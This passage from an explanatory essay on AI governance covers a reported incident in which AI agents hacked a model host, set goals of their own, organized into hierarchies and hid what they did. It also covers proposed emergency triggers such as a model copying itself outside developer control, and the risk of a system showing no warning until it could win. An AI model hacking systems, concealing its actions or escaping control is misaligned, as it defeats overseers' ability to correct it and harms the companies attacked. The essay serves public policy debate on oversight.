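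A recent UN brief shows what a shared analysis might look like. In July 2026, OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in September a UN scientific panel published a brief on the incident. *Traditional Safety Measures are 'Unraveling' as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns* (Wright, 2026) reports the panel's finding that agents given a seemingly harmless task can set dangerous goals of their own, organize into hierarchies and try to hide what they have done. Other companies could look for the same behavior in their own models. But there is less agreement about requiring companies to hand over their logs, since details that help outsiders understand a failure may also help competitors build a stronger model.

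Many people also prefer reversible steps. A company can offer a model through its own servers, where it can switch the model off, before publishing weights that nobody can recall. A ministry can try AI in one office and keep the staff who know the work. Supporters of a ban say it is reversible too, because governments could lift it later. Opponents reply that a ban would have effects that nobody can reverse, such as the deaths of patients waiting for a cure.

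Governments could also decide in advance what would make them act. NUS Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose* describes the legal scholar Jon Truby's proposal for a UN-backed emergency plan with agreed warning signs, crisis triggers, shutdown measures and a single communication channel. For example, if a model copied itself to computers outside its developer's control, every company in the participating countries might have to stop training larger models for 90 days. Agreeing on this beforehand would make it harder to explain such an event away, as Anthropic did at first when it told Congress that its models' intrusions were a misconfiguration.

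The harder decision would come on day 91, if investigators still couldn't say why it had happened. Scher and colleagues would keep the stop in place until developers could show that it was safe to continue. Even O'Sullivan, who distrusts talk of superintelligence, suggests that developers could be required to demonstrate safety before deployment. Someone who follows Wildavsky would be more inclined to let work resume with better defenses, because a longer stop would prevent people from learning. A company would worry about rivals in countries that had never stopped. A trigger also wouldn't catch a system that gave no warning sign until it could win, so relying on triggers alone would leave governments exposed to the error that supporters of a ban fear most.
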